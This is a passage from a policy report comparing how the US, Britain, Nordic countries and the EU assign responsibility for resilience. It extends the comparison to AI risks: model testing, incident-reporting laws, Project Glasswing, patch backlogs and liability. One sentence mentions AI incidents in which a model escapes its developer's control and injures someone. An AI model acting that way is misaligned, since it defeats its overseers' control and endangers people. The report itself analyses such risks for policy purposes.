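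| CISA, as coordinator | Yes | Mostly over federal agencies | Yes, but less than before | Congress, with GAO's help |
| Councils under ANCHOR-CI | To advise | None | Mostly their members' | Homeland security secretary |
| Information-sharing centres | To their members | None | Mostly members' fees | Their members |
| NERC and FERC, for bulk electricity | Yes | Yes | Yes, from customers | FERC for NERC, Congress for FERC |
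| States, under the 2025 order | Vague | Varies | None from the order | State legislatures |
| Alliance for Critical Infrastructure | One it chose | None over outsiders | Its members' | Its members |

Only operators and the electricity arrangement have all four parts, and an operator has them only for its own network. Electricity is the more useful precedent because NERC and FERC can require a company to spend money for its neighbours' benefit. Congress gave them that power after a blackout that affected 50 million people.

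Even NERC and FERC oversee only their own sector. If hospitals, banks and water companies all came to rely on the same AI model, a bad update could disrupt most of the 16 sectors in a morning, and each lead agency would hear mainly from its own companies. CISA is the federal agency responsible for looking across all of them, but it has told GAO that work on the sectors' AI risk assessments can't resume until the White House finishes reviewing NSM-22. That review was due in September 2025.

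## What happened when other countries named someone responsible for resilience?

Britain makes a lead department responsible for each type of risk, such as a pandemic, even when the effects reach far beyond that department's field. American lead agencies are each responsible for a sector, such as water. The British approach ought to close the main gap in the American system, because a department is still responsible for a danger that crosses sectors. The Covid-19 pandemic tested this approach severely. Sweden, Finland, Denmark and the European Union have tried other arrangements, though there is less evidence on how well those work.

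### Britain's lead departments

The British government keeps a classified list, the National Security Risk Assessment, of the worst emergencies that could plausibly happen in the next two to five years. It also releases a public version, the National Risk Register, last updated in July 2026. According to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), each risk has one department responsible for it. That department estimates how likely the event is and how much harm it would do, using a "reasonable worst-case scenario", meaning the worst version that is still plausible. Panels of outside experts review the estimate. The department must then make sure that plans exist for response and recovery.

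In a national power cut, for example, the energy department would work with the grid's operator to get the electricity back. The health department would look after hospitals and the education department after schools. The Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, would coordinate their work.

The Department of Health and Social Care was, and still is, responsible for pandemic risk, and it knew about the danger. When Matt Hancock became health secretary in July 2018, his first briefing included an official's note that put the chance of an influenza pandemic at 3% in any given year, or about one in seven over five years, with 750,000 deaths in the reasonable worst case.

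### What the Covid-19 Inquiry found

Heather Hallett, a retired judge, chairs the public inquiry into Britain's handling of the pandemic. She concluded in its first report, *Module 1* (Hallett, 2024), that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. The government's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and dealt with influenza, and officials virtually abandoned it once the coronavirus arrived.

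Although there was one lead department, the work was split among many groups. Public Health England, an agency under the health department, had separate teams for exercises, training, modelling, behavioural science and several other areas. Two more boards dealt with pandemic influenza. The health department had never made sure that these groups together provided a standing capacity to respond to a large outbreak. Hallett called the wider system "labyrinthine" and found that nobody could give a good reason for its complexity. Witnesses defended it only by saying that the people inside it understood it.

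The overlaps hid gaps. One group of officials ran a programme for rare, highly dangerous infections and another planned for influenza. Nobody properly considered whether the first group's methods for stopping a disease from spreading would be useful to the second. Emma Reed, the civil servant whose remit included pandemic preparedness, told the Inquiry that no one had discussed quarantine or contact tracing with her. The government had also abolished the ministerial committee that had overseen such risks.

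A better-run health department might have avoided these management failures. But Hallett argues for dropping the lead department altogether, because even a well-run one has no power to settle disputes between departments. If the health department had decided that Britain needed health checks at the border, it would have had to direct the Home Office to build them, possibly over objections from the departments for trade and foreign affairs. If it had wanted financial support for people at home, the Treasury might reasonably have worried about the cost. The health department was also not well placed to coordinate with the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which run much of their own emergency planning.

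When the pandemic came, the prime minister's office and the Cabinet Office took charge anyway, so the department that had owned the preparation did not lead the response. Hallett therefore wanted the Cabinet Office to lead on preparing for "whole-system" emergencies, those that strain every part of government at once, and lead departments to keep only the narrower ones. (The complaint is older than Covid. In evidence that UK Parliament published, a witness who claims to have devised the National Security Council, the committee of senior ministers on security, gave the shortcomings of lead departments in making decisions as one reason for creating it.)

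The argument about authority is convincing, but it explains less about why the plan was for the wrong disease. A unit inside the Cabinet Office had for years produced the national risk assessments, which consistently ranked influenza as the biggest civil emergency risk. Moving the job to the Cabinet Office would have given it to an organisation that had made the same mistake.

Hallett seems to have seen this, because two of her other recommendations concern outside criticism. She wanted "red teams", groups from outside government to attack official plans, and an independent body with a basis in law. Under the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry Recommendations*, that body would advise all four governments of the United Kingdom, assess how ready they were, consult charities and local directors of public health, and recommend what capabilities to build. It would not command anyone, so it would have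 been a permanent critic of the owner rather than the owner itself. *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report* (Markson, 2025) reports that Hallett called it the "most important" of her ten recommendations.

### Why the government kept its lead departments

The UK government (2025) replied in January 2025 that it broadly agreed with the Inquiry, but declined to abolish the lead departments. It argued that responsibility should belong to whoever has the best knowledge of a subject, the best contacts and the means to act. The Cabinet Office would take a larger role alongside the departments. In a progress update that July, the UK government (2025) went further and described the Cabinet Office as co-leader for every whole-system risk. It added that duplicating the departments' work at the centre would only confuse people about whom to talk to.

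The UK government published its Resilience Action Plan on the same day. In it, the government admitted that it had not been as prepared for Covid as it should have been, but it still planned for every risk on its list through a lead department.

| What the Inquiry asked for | What the government chose | Where it stood in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A committee of ministers under the prime minister or deputy | A committee initially under another senior minister, the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster | In place since July 2024 |
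| No lead departments for whole-system emergencies | Lead departments, with the Cabinet Office as co-leader | Guidance on their duties, first promised for 2025, due in autumn 2026 |
| An independent body set up by law | Panels of experts, with chairs from outside government | One pilot in December 2025, with the full programme still to launch |
| A report within three months of each exercise | A report in up to 12 months for the largest exercises | Report on the autumn 2025 pandemic exercise due in winter 2026 |

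*UK Resilience Academy* (Jarvis, 2026), a minister's written reply to a parliamentary question, confirms that the panels are the government's answer to Hallett's most important recommendation. They may be good critics, but the Cabinet Office instructs a training body, the UK Resilience Academy, to convene them, and they will examine some of the Cabinet Office's own work. No law would stop a future government from quietly dropping them.

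Co-leadership also has a drawback. A 2022 government review, which Hallett quotes, had already found that in new kinds of crisis "departments are reluctant to take responsibility", while the Cabinet Office was sometimes reluctant to give it up. The government's remedy is a written plan for each catastrophic risk, with thresholds at which the Cabinet Office takes over the response. These plans should help once an emergency has begun, but it is less clear how they help in the years before, when nothing crosses a threshold and either leader can assume the other is monitoring the risk.

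The National Resilience Committee's *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026), from a House of Lords inquiry, contains the government's fullest defence. Angela Eagle, the security minister, argued that a separate national agency would have to be ready for everything without having any specialist knowledge. Roger Hargreaves, the Cabinet Office official in charge of civil contingencies, made a better point about incentives. Local resilience forums bring together councils, the emergency services and the health service, each with its own legal duties. If Parliament turned the forums into separate bodies, Hargreaves said, the members "would simply pass on their responsibilities to that new structure".

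That is a real danger in naming an owner, and Hallett's report doesn't fully address it. Eagle also gave a good example of what central government does not know. During Covid, it told the Wirral, near Liverpool, that 8,000 or 9,000 residents would need to shield at home. Local people found out for themselves that the true figure was three or four times that.

In November 2026 the Lords' National Resilience Committee judged in *Are we ready?* (2026) that the country was underprepared and the government apparently complacent. It found dozens of committees, strategies and plans with "resilience" in the title, most of which did not connect with one another. Hallett had found something similar two years earlier. UK Parliament's *Government must act urgently to prepare UK for growing risks* (2026) lists the committee's remedies, which include a Cabinet minister responsible only for resilience,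 a chief resilience officer at the top rank of the civil service, and legal duties for businesses the country cannot do without. The committee also wants to put the local forums on a statutory footing, which Hargreaves had warned against.

Nobody can yet say whether the revised British model works better than the old one. The government held its largest ever pandemic exercise in autumn 2025, and the 2026 National Capabilities Assessment covered 23 capabilities, but that assessment is internal. The Cabinet Office gives one paragraph to AI risks such as deepfakes, in a list of longer-term challenges. In that paragraph, it promises to "continue to explore" the risks but does not assign them to any department.

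### Sweden and the jobs nobody does in peacetime

Swedish crisis management starts from what officials call the responsibility principle, under which whoever runs a function in normal times also runs it in a crisis or a war. Regions keep running hospitals in an epidemic, and municipalities keep running care homes. Nobody has to work out in the middle of an emergency who has taken over, and people do work they already know.

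The principle gives little guidance when a crisis creates a job that nobody was doing before. In spring 2020, Sweden needed to test large numbers of people for Covid outside hospitals. The Public Health Agency, the 21 regions and the national government took months to settle who should organise the tests and who should pay, and large-scale testing began only when the first wave was nearly over. The Corona Commission, the official Swedish inquiry, criticised the delay. Its final report in 2022 concluded that the government should have taken the lead from the beginning and had relied too heavily on the Public Health Agency.

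A peacetime reform can also unintentionally leave a duty without an owner. Sweden's state pharmacy company once had a duty to prepare for medicine shortages. When the country ended the company's monopoly in 2009, that duty lapsed and no one clearly took it over. In 2018 the Swedish National Audit Office found that the state had not done enough to secure supplies of food and medicines in a crisis.

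Since October 2022 Sweden has had a second layer of responsibility. About sixty agencies have emergency duties, and the government placed most of them in ten preparedness sectors, with one agency coordinating each sector. The Energy Agency coordinates energy supply, for instance, and the National Food Agency coordinates food and drinking water. A coordinating agency plans with the others in its sector, but it does not take over their responsibilities and generally cannot give them orders. Each agency pays for this work mostly from its ordinary budget and answers to the government. This looks much like the American arrangement and probably has the same weakness.

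Sweden's excess mortality over the whole pandemic was among the lowest in Europe, despite the confusion over testing and the many early deaths in care homes. How a country fares depends on much besides who is given which duties, including how people live and how closely they follow advice, so a single crisis is weak evidence for or against any of these systems.

### Finland's supply agency

Finland divides the work in much the same way on paper. Its Security Strategy for Society, which the government renewed in 2025, lists the functions the country must keep going in any emergency, such as leadership, defence, internal security and the economy. Each ministry is responsible for the tasks in its own field. A Security Committee of senior officials helps the ministries coordinate but does not command them.

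Finland differs in having a National Emergency Supply Agency, which has a narrower task and its own source of money. The agency answers to the economy ministry and is responsible for keeping essential goods and services available when normal trade breaks down. It holds reserves of fuel, grain, medical supplies and other materials. In 2018 the government set a target of holding enough imported fuel for about five months of normal use. A small charge on electricity and fuels pays for the reserves through a fund outside the state budget, so the agency does not have to compete with hospitals and schools for money each year.

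The agency also works with companies through "pools", one for each industry, such as food retailing or electricity. Firms in a pool study the threats they face, compare plans and practise together. A trade association often runs the pool's daily work. Membership is mostly voluntary, although separate laws require companies in fields such as energy and telecommunications to prepare. The state relies on the companies' knowledge but pays for the stocks itself, because no company would hold them for everybody else's benefit.

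When Covid spread in March 2020, Finland could open its reserves of protective equipment, while its neighbours had largely run down theirs after the Cold War. Within weeks, however, the agency had agreed to spend about €10 million on face masks through two private dealers, and masks from the first delivery turned out to be unfit for hospital use. The purchase was an embarrassing failure, but the Finns knew at once who was responsible, and the agency's chief executive lost the job within days. In Britain, Hallett needed a public inquiry to establish who had been responsible for what.

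### Denmark's new ministry

Denmark went furthest in making a minister responsible for resilience. In August 2024 the prime minister created a Ministry of Resilience and Preparedness. The ministry took over the Danish Emergency Management Agency, a national rescue service, from the defence ministry, along with civilian cybersecurity work that had been split between a military intelligence service and the digital ministry. At the start of 2025, a new agency under the ministry began coordinating preparedness across sectors.

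The change gave one minister a budget and staff, and made that minister answerable to parliament. But Denmark kept its version of the Swedish principle, under which the energy authorities remain responsible for energy and the health authorities for health. The armed forces and the police also stayed under their existing ministries. When unidentified drones closed Copenhagen's airport for several hours in September 2025, the police led the response, and the justice and defence ministers were prominent in explaining it to the public.

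This was reasonable, since catching whoever flies drones over an airport is police work. But it shows how much of a crisis can fall outside a preparedness ministry's remit. The ministry's record is also too short to tell whether it made Danish hospitals or power companies any readier. The British resilience minister proposed by the Lords committee would face the same limits unless that minister could direct other departments.

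### The European Union puts the duty on operators

In December 2022, the European Union (EU) adopted two laws that give legal duties to the organisations that run essential services and require each member country to name authorities to supervise them.

The Critical Entities Resilience Directive covers physical and other non-cyber dangers, from floods to sabotage, in eleven sectors.

1. Each country adopts a national strategy, assesses its own risks and names one or more authorities.
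2. It identifies its critical operators, which it had to do by July 17, 2026.
3. An operator has nine months from being told to assess its own risks, and ten months to put protective measures in place.
4. If something seriously disrupts its service, the operator has to make a first report, normally within 24 hours.

An operator that a country named on the last permitted day therefore has until about mid-2027 to be ready.

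The other law, NIS2 (the second directive on network and information security), covers cybersecurity and applies to many more organisations, including most medium-sized and large ones in 18 sectors. A company's management has to approve its security measures and can be held liable if the company breaks the rules. For the most important companies, countries must set the maximum fine to at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The authorities can carry out inspections and give binding orders, which is far more than the US Environmental Protection Agency can do for the cybersecurity of water systems.

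Operators usually pay for their own measures. Countries are supposed to give the authorities enough staff and money, but the directives provide neither. Operators answer to the authority and the authority answers to its own government, in an unusually long chain of accountability. If a government fails to carry out the directive, the European Commission can take it to the EU's highest court.

Most EU countries missed the October 17, 2024 deadline to write both directives into national law. The next month the Commission opened proceedings against 23 of the 27 over NIS2 and 24 over the other directive. In May 2025 it sent a second warning about NIS2 to 19 of them. Even the Nordic members were late. Finland's cybersecurity law took effect in April 2025, Denmark's in July 2025 and Sweden's in January 2026. It will be some years before anyone can compare how operators cope with real disruptions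 under the new rules.

### What size, trust and a dangerous neighbour change

The entries here simplify a good deal, particularly on money.

| Arrangement | Duty | Authority | Money | Forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British lead department | Yes, for its own risks | Over its own field, not other departments | Its own budget | Parliament and auditors |
| Cabinet Office | Shared, for whole-system risks | The prime minister's backing | Its own budget | Parliament, with expert panels to come |
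| Swedish sector agency | To coordinate its sector | Little over other agencies | State budget | The government and auditors |
| Finnish supply agency | Yes, for essential supplies | Its own reserves, and agreements with firms | A charge on energy | The economy ministry |
| Danish resilience ministry | To coordinate preparedness | Over its own agencies | State budget | Parliament |
| Operators under the EU directives | Yes, for their own services | Over their own services | Their own revenue | The national authority |

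Finland's supply agency comes closest to fully owning a task that reaches beyond one organisation, partly because its task is smaller than the others'. It is also the hardest to copy, because companies share their weaknesses with the state and with competitors on the expectation that neither will abuse the knowledge. Finland has about 5.6 million people, so an industry's key managers can plausibly know one another. Since 1961 it has run national defence courses that bring together leaders from politics, business, the civil service and the media. A country of 70 million could set up the same pools by decree, but their members might not share anything useful.

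Finland also has a border of more than 1,300 kilometres with Russia, fought two wars against the Soviet Union and never stopped preparing for another. A threat that everyone recognises makes it much easier to ask firms for time and the public for money. Sizeland (2025), in *For the US and the free world, security demands a resilience-first approach*, describes an extreme case from the first day of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. A defence ministry official asked a cybersecurity entrepreneur for help, without giving any orders, and thousands of volunteers had signed up by nightfall. Sweden and Denmark both reorganised their systems as the danger from Russia grew, so that danger partly explains even their peacetime reforms.

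Because Finland faces a military threat, it also knows what to prepare for. Its planners have long assumed that war or a blockade could cut off imports, and an auditor can check how many months of fuel are in the tanks. Britain's health department also planned and stocked supplies for a specific threat, influenza. It then faced a disease that its plan did not fit, and counting the supplies in its warehouses would not have revealed the problem beforehand.

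## Who does what for AI resilience today?

Much of governments' effort to prepare for AI in 2026 has gone into one danger, AI models that find flaws in software faster than people can repair them. That danger deserves attention because it has already arrived. But governments risk being unprepared for a different one, as Britain was when it prepared for influenza and got a coronavirus. For example, people with a duty to act give much less attention to hospitals becoming unable to work without their AI systems.

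The table gives the position in the United States, the European Union and Britain in December 2026. It simplifies a good deal.

| Task | Who acts | Under what duty | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting threats | Developers and government testers | Law in the EU and some US states, otherwise consent | Someone to track how far hospitals and utilities depend on AI |
| Warning | Developers, who report to state and EU offices | Law, for the worst incidents | A duty to pass warnings on to operators |
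| Fixing weaknesses | Software makers and operators, with a US clearinghouse | Partly law in the EU, mostly voluntary in the US | People to write, test and install the fixes |
| Responding | Operators, and in the US a White House task force | Operators' own duties, and the president's instruction | Known powers and money for the task force |
| Compensating | Courts | General liability law | Payment for most knock-on losses |
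| Learning | State offices and researchers | Law for some yearly summaries | Someone who must find out why an incident happened |
| Funding | Developers, charities and existing agency budgets | Hardly any | Steady money that doesn't depend on volunteers |

### Who tests the models?

The nearest thing to an American plan is Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), makes the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) responsible for deciding which AI models count as "covered frontier models", based on a classified test of how well a model can hack. A developer can then let the government examine a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, which the developer and the government can choose together. Earlier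 drafts set the period at 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

The scheme is voluntary and does not authorise licensing of new models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that risks could be missed if a major developer declines to take part, if the criteria are too narrow, or if 30 days is too short. It also mentions that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities. Developers would presumably consider this when deciding whether to volunteer.

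The test covers only hacking. A model that could help someone design a pathogen but was mediocre at breaking into computers would not count as a covered model. The National Institute of Standards and Technology could still examine such a model under its older agreements to examine new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, but those agreements did not include other developers or provide for publishing results.

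Britain's AI Security Institute, a research body inside the government's science and technology department, also tests models with the developers' consent. The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks. Since August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand information, test models itself and seek fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

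These bodies mostly look at models. Nobody has a clear duty to find out whether, for example, half a country's hospitals depend on the same model. In the United States, the sector lead agencies' AI risk assessments would be the natural place to examine this, but CISA's work on them has stalled.

### Where do warnings go?

Several laws require companies to tell a public office when AI goes badly wrong.

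| Law | Who must report | To whom | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of the largest models | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | Large developers of such models | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
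| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Developers | The AI Office | "Without undue delay", or 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Companies that put the system on the market | National authorities | 2 to 15 days, once the rules apply |

Illinois has a similar law that also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), describes it as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028. An auditor could notice that a developer had failed to report something, which is hard for an office that waits for reports.

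If the ambulance service whose AI system ranked heart attacks too low were in Los Angeles, probably no one would have to file a report under SB 53. The law covers events such as a model escaping its developer's control and injuring someone, or harm on the scale of dozens of deaths. A few patients who waited too long would not qualify, and the law doesn't require the software firm or the ambulance service to report anything. In the EU, AI systems that rank emergency calls count as high-risk, so the firm that sold the system would have to report a death within 10 days. But in May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone most of the high-risk rules until December 2027.

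Even a reported incident may not reach the people who need to know. California's emergency office can pass reports to other agencies, but has no duty to warn a hospital that uses the model involved. The reports are exempt from public-records requests, which is reasonable because a detailed account of a weakness would help attackers. From 2027 the office will publish a yearly summary without company names, so a hospital could read about a failure months later and not be able to tell whether it was using the model that failed.

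The summary is also the main way to learn from incidents under the California law. The emergency office has to review developers' reports, but it doesn't have to work out why a model failed or check whether anyone fixed the cause.

### Project Glasswing and the rush to patch

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public, because it was unusually good at hacking. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations so they could find flaws in their own software before attackers did. Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software, were among the first members. Anthropic extended access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations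 to open-source security groups.

Some people suspected Anthropic of exaggerating the danger for publicity. Epoch AI (2026), a research group, examined the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and found a real jump in Mythos' ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but a less clear practical gain in finding them.

Anthropic had good reason to begin with members whose software is widely used, since one repair to a popular operating system protects millions of customers. But no law required Anthropic to hold the model back or specified how to choose who should have it. A rural hospital could only hope that the members would find the flaws that affected it. The members also had only a short head start before June 9, when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to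 a weaker model.

Finding a flaw is only the start of the work:

1. Someone finds the flaw and checks that it is real.
2. They report it to whoever maintains the software, often a company but sometimes a few volunteers.
3. The maintainer writes a patch, a small change that removes the flaw.
4. The maintainer tells users that the patch exists.
5. Each operator works out whether it runs the software, tests the patch and installs it.

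AI has made the first step much faster, and it lets attackers turn a newly discovered flaw into a working attack within minutes. The other steps still depend heavily on people. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the security company Mandiant reported in March 2026 that patches were arriving an average of seven days after attackers had a way in. The last step can take even longer, because few products come with a list of the open-source code they contain. After a flaw was found in the logging tool Log4j in 2021, CISA and the industry needed months to find and repair the affected software, according to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*.

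Suppose a power company's engineers can test and install ten patches a week, and eight arrive. If AI doubles that to sixteen, the backlog grows by six a week and passes 150 after half a year. The company can leave some flaws open, which helps attackers, or install patches without testing them properly, which can break its own systems.

#### A clearinghouse at the Treasury

To relieve this pressure, the June order directed the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for flaws that AI finds. The White House (2026) launched it in July under the name Gold Eagle, using the "existing authorities and resources of the federal government". Reports come in through a platform at Carnegie Mellon University. Gold Eagle is supposed to check them, remove duplicates, decide which flaws are most urgent and get patches to the people who need them. CISA and the Defense Department help run it.

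A good clearinghouse could keep many engineers from duplicating work on the same flaw. It could also tell a water company which of its sixteen patches to install first, based on what the government knows about foreign hackers' targets. Katie Moussouris, who runs a company that advises on handling reports of flaws, told Cybersecurity Dive that this would be "real value if it is executed well". But she said the team at Carnegie Mellon has too few analysts, so reports could wait for weeks or months. A single store of unrepaired flaws is also an obvious target for hackers.

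Other experts asked why the Treasury was in charge. Large banks were among the first to use Mythos, which partly explains the choice, but Congress had already given CISA the job of making people aware of software flaws. Alex Stamos, a security executive, argued for restaffing CISA and otherwise leaving the work to companies. Several industry groups have set up their own hubs. Some of these critics sell security services or run a competing hub, so they have an interest in the answer. Still, the complaint about duplicated duties seems right, because a researcher who finds a serious flaw now has to work out whom to tell and in what order.

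Gold Eagle does not handle attacks in progress. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, says companies should keep reporting those through the older channels. It also advises them to check whether the law protecting companies that share threat information covers what they send to Gold Eagle.

Operators can ignore the clearinghouse. CISA's binding directive on which flaws to repair first applies only to federal agencies. The EU relies more on legal requirements. Since September 2026, its Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report a flaw within 24 hours of learning that attackers are using it, and from December 2027 they will also have to supply security updates. The act leaves installation to operators, whose own duties come from the NIS2 directive.

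#### The November outages

In November 2026, computer failures hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the Federal Aviation Administration and the NSA within days of one another. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) write in the Associated Press report *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* that the problems seemed to come from routine updates, security patches and other malfunctions. The administration said it had no sign that the outages were connected or that criminals had caused them. But the director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to the rush to patch flaws that AI had found.

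This is thin evidence that hurried patching generally causes outages, because it concerns one outage and depends on one official's explanation. But it fits what anyone would expect when the same number of people have to test more patches. It also suggests that money and expertise are not enough to avoid the problem, since the NSA has plenty of both.

| Step | Who decided? | Who paid? | Who answered, and to whom? |
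|---|---|---|---|
| Early access to Mythos | Anthropic | Anthropic, for much of the use, and members, for staff time | Anthropic, to its own board |
| Ranking flaws through Gold Eagle | The Treasury, with CISA and the Defense Department | Existing agency budgets | The agencies, to the president and Congress |
| Writing a patch | The software's maintainer | The maintainer, or volunteers with their evenings | Companies, to customers; volunteers, to hardly anyone |
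| Installing it | The operator | The operator | The operator, to its owners, customers and any regulator |

Someone was in charge of each step, but nobody was responsible for matching the pace at which flaws were found to operators' capacity to deal with the patches. Anthropic's decisions helped determine how many flaws came to light and when, and the operators had no say in those decisions.

The June order would let the government help choose who gets early access next time, if the developer agrees. It also told CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. This is a sensible answer to the complaint that Glasswing favoured big companies. But unless a small utility also gets someone to make repairs, access to a powerful model will mainly give it a longer list of things to fix.

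### Who would take charge in a crisis?

On October 4, 2026, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, named with the term he had recently told federal agencies to use instead of "artificial intelligence". *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar* (Riley, 2026) reports that Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with three vice chairs. They are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office; and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) instead describes Clayton and Ferguson as joint heads. The vice president and the defence and Treasury secretaries are also members. The Force reports to Trump and the White House chief of staff.

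Its charter gives it the job of planning responses to AI-enabled "threats to our society". That is closer to a duty for societal resilience as a whole than anything else in the federal government. But the same sentence of the charter also gives it the job of preventing overregulation that would stifle innovation. The two aims can conflict, for example if the best way to keep hospitals running were to make software firms pay for backups. Clayton has said that "the risk of not being first is high", which suggests that avoiding overregulation might take priority in such a conflict.

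The Force's powers are unclear. It is supposed to coordinate the government's dealings with operators, AI companies and public-interest groups, and to recommend how agencies can respond better with the powers they already have. No public order appears to have given it powers of its own since October, so a developer that refused to cooperate may not be breaking any of its rules. The News International's *‘Super Intelligence Force’* (2026) reports that technology executives signed a White House accord that Trump described as morally binding, but no court or inspector can enforce a moral obligation. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that when the accord came out on September 29, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

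*White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) points out that the Force does not include CISA. Clayton, Michael and the defence secretary can represent intelligence and the military, and the Treasury secretary can represent banks. None of the officials Riley and Ruberry name runs the lead agency for water or hospitals. In a crisis that crossed sectors, the Force would have to find people who know each sector, and CISA would have to learn what the Force wanted.

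Some of this may change soon. The Force has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities, and Ruberry writes that the report will determine what the federal government is responsible for. Meanwhile, *President Trump Unleashes Whole-of-Government Effort to Protect America's Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a White House release of November 26, describes a coordinated effort that begins with modernising federal systems. That would help the government protect itself, the part of the job where it already had the most authority.

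All of these arrangements also depend on presidents continuing to want them. The Congressional Research Service notes that some tasks in the June order resemble tasks in President Biden's 2023 AI order, which Trump revoked on his first day back in office. An agency that had hired people for the earlier work would have had good reason to hesitate before hiring for similar work again.

Europe and Britain have no direct equivalent of the Force and would use their existing emergency systems. Mengesha and colleagues found that no one in Britain is responsible for working out what its systems would need to do in an AI crisis.

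### Who pays the victims?

Nobody has set up a general fund for people harmed by AI, so most of them would have to sue. The incident-reporting laws don't help them much. A developer that breaks SB 53 can face a penalty of up to $1 million, but the state collects it.

Europe is about to make it easier to sue the makers of software, including AI. EU countries have until December 9, 2026 to apply a revised Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product. Someone who is injured no longer has to prove that the maker was careless, only that the product was defective and caused the harm. A court can presume either point if the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove. This is a form of the strict liability that Nissenbaum recommended for software.

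If hackers made an AI agent flood a family's kitchen, the family might be able to claim under the directive. The water company could not, because the directive compensates only individuals. A café that lost a week's business because its water was cut off could not either, though it might have a claim under national law. This is a large omission for resilience, because most of the cost of an infrastructure failure can fall on people whose own property is undamaged. The European Commission also proposed a separate AI liability law but dropped it in 2025.

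Americans harmed by AI rely mainly on ordinary state laws about negligence and defective products. A court may decide how much testing a careful developer or power company should have done, but that could take years.

### What do companies contribute?

Governments can't easily tell whether all this activity makes a country more resilient. Gandhi and colleagues' Societal Capacity Assessment Framework was a first attempt to measure this. It uses public data to rate a country's vulnerability (background conditions, such as poor health, that make harm more likely), its capacity to cope with a shock, and its capacity to adapt. Its trial on Australia covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Gandhi and colleagues considered including loss of control over AI, but judged that the definitions weren't ready.

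The country version of the framework measures the society into which a company releases its product. In August 2026, Simons and colleagues adapted it to measure the company's effects on that society. They focused on companies that deploy AI agents, including those that don't train models, because these companies decide how much an agent may do without asking and which customers they encourage to use it.

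The 16 indicators are based mainly on the highest priorities in a University of California, Berkeley guide to managing the risks of AI agents. The guide's recommended actions were sorted by whether each mainly affects background vulnerability, prevention of harm or recovery from it. Two indicators, one on vulnerability and one on changing society for the better, were added because the guide had little on either.

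| Capacity | What the indicators look for |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability | How widely the company deploys agents, how much they can do without approval, whether it presents them as workers, and which uses it forbids |
| Coping | Ways to stop an agent quickly, records of what it did, human review of risky decisions, and repair of any harm |
| Adaptive | Agents' identities and permissions, public incident reports, rewards for finding faults, fixed risk limits, testing before release, and attacks by outside testers |
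| Adaptive, with lasting effects on society | Sharing AI tools for defence, and giving customers controls over their agents |

They then tried the indicators on Microsoft, because it sells agents to businesses and governments on a huge scale and publishes an unusual amount about them, so a gap in its documents would be more informative. They had looked at other companies' documents first, to avoid designing the indicators around what Microsoft discloses. They searched 21 Microsoft documents for 306 keywords, read the matches, kept 142 excerpts and asked whether each was a firm commitment or an aspiration.

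Microsoft did best where it can sell resilience, such as through security products and tools for controlling what each agent can do. It did worse on promises that might cost it money or invite blame, including emergency shutdown, limits it would never cross, public incident reports and help for people its agents harm. Its documents describe a deliberate move from AI assistants towards "digital workers", which makes customers more dependent on the technology. Microsoft classifies many of the riskiest uses as sensitive, which triggers an internal notification, but it does not forbid them.

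Microsoft writes quite often about subjects on which it commits to little. Of the 142 keyword excerpts, 25 came from the indicator on risk limits, more than from any other, and 15 came from the one on correcting errors. Scoring companies by how often they mention safety would therefore give a much more favorable picture.

The study can't show how resilient Microsoft's products are, because what a company publishes may omit some of its practices or describe ones it doesn't follow. Simons and colleagues also haven't tested whether a second team would sort the excerpts the same way, or whether companies that do well on the indicators have fewer incidents. They suspect that other companies would show the same gaps because those companies face the same incentives. Public goods theory also predicts this, but a study of one company can't confirm it.

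### Who pays for resilience?

A research fellowship and a grant from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, funded the Microsoft study. This is fairly typical of research on AI resilience, which depends on funders continuing to make grants.

Britain's AI Security Institute opened one of the first government schemes for AI resilience in 2024. It offered £4 million for research on protecting the systems in which society uses AI, with up to £200,000 for each project. The money is useful as seed funding because nobody yet knows which measures work. But at about six pence per person in Britain, it would not go far towards training hospital staff or fitting manual controls to pumps.

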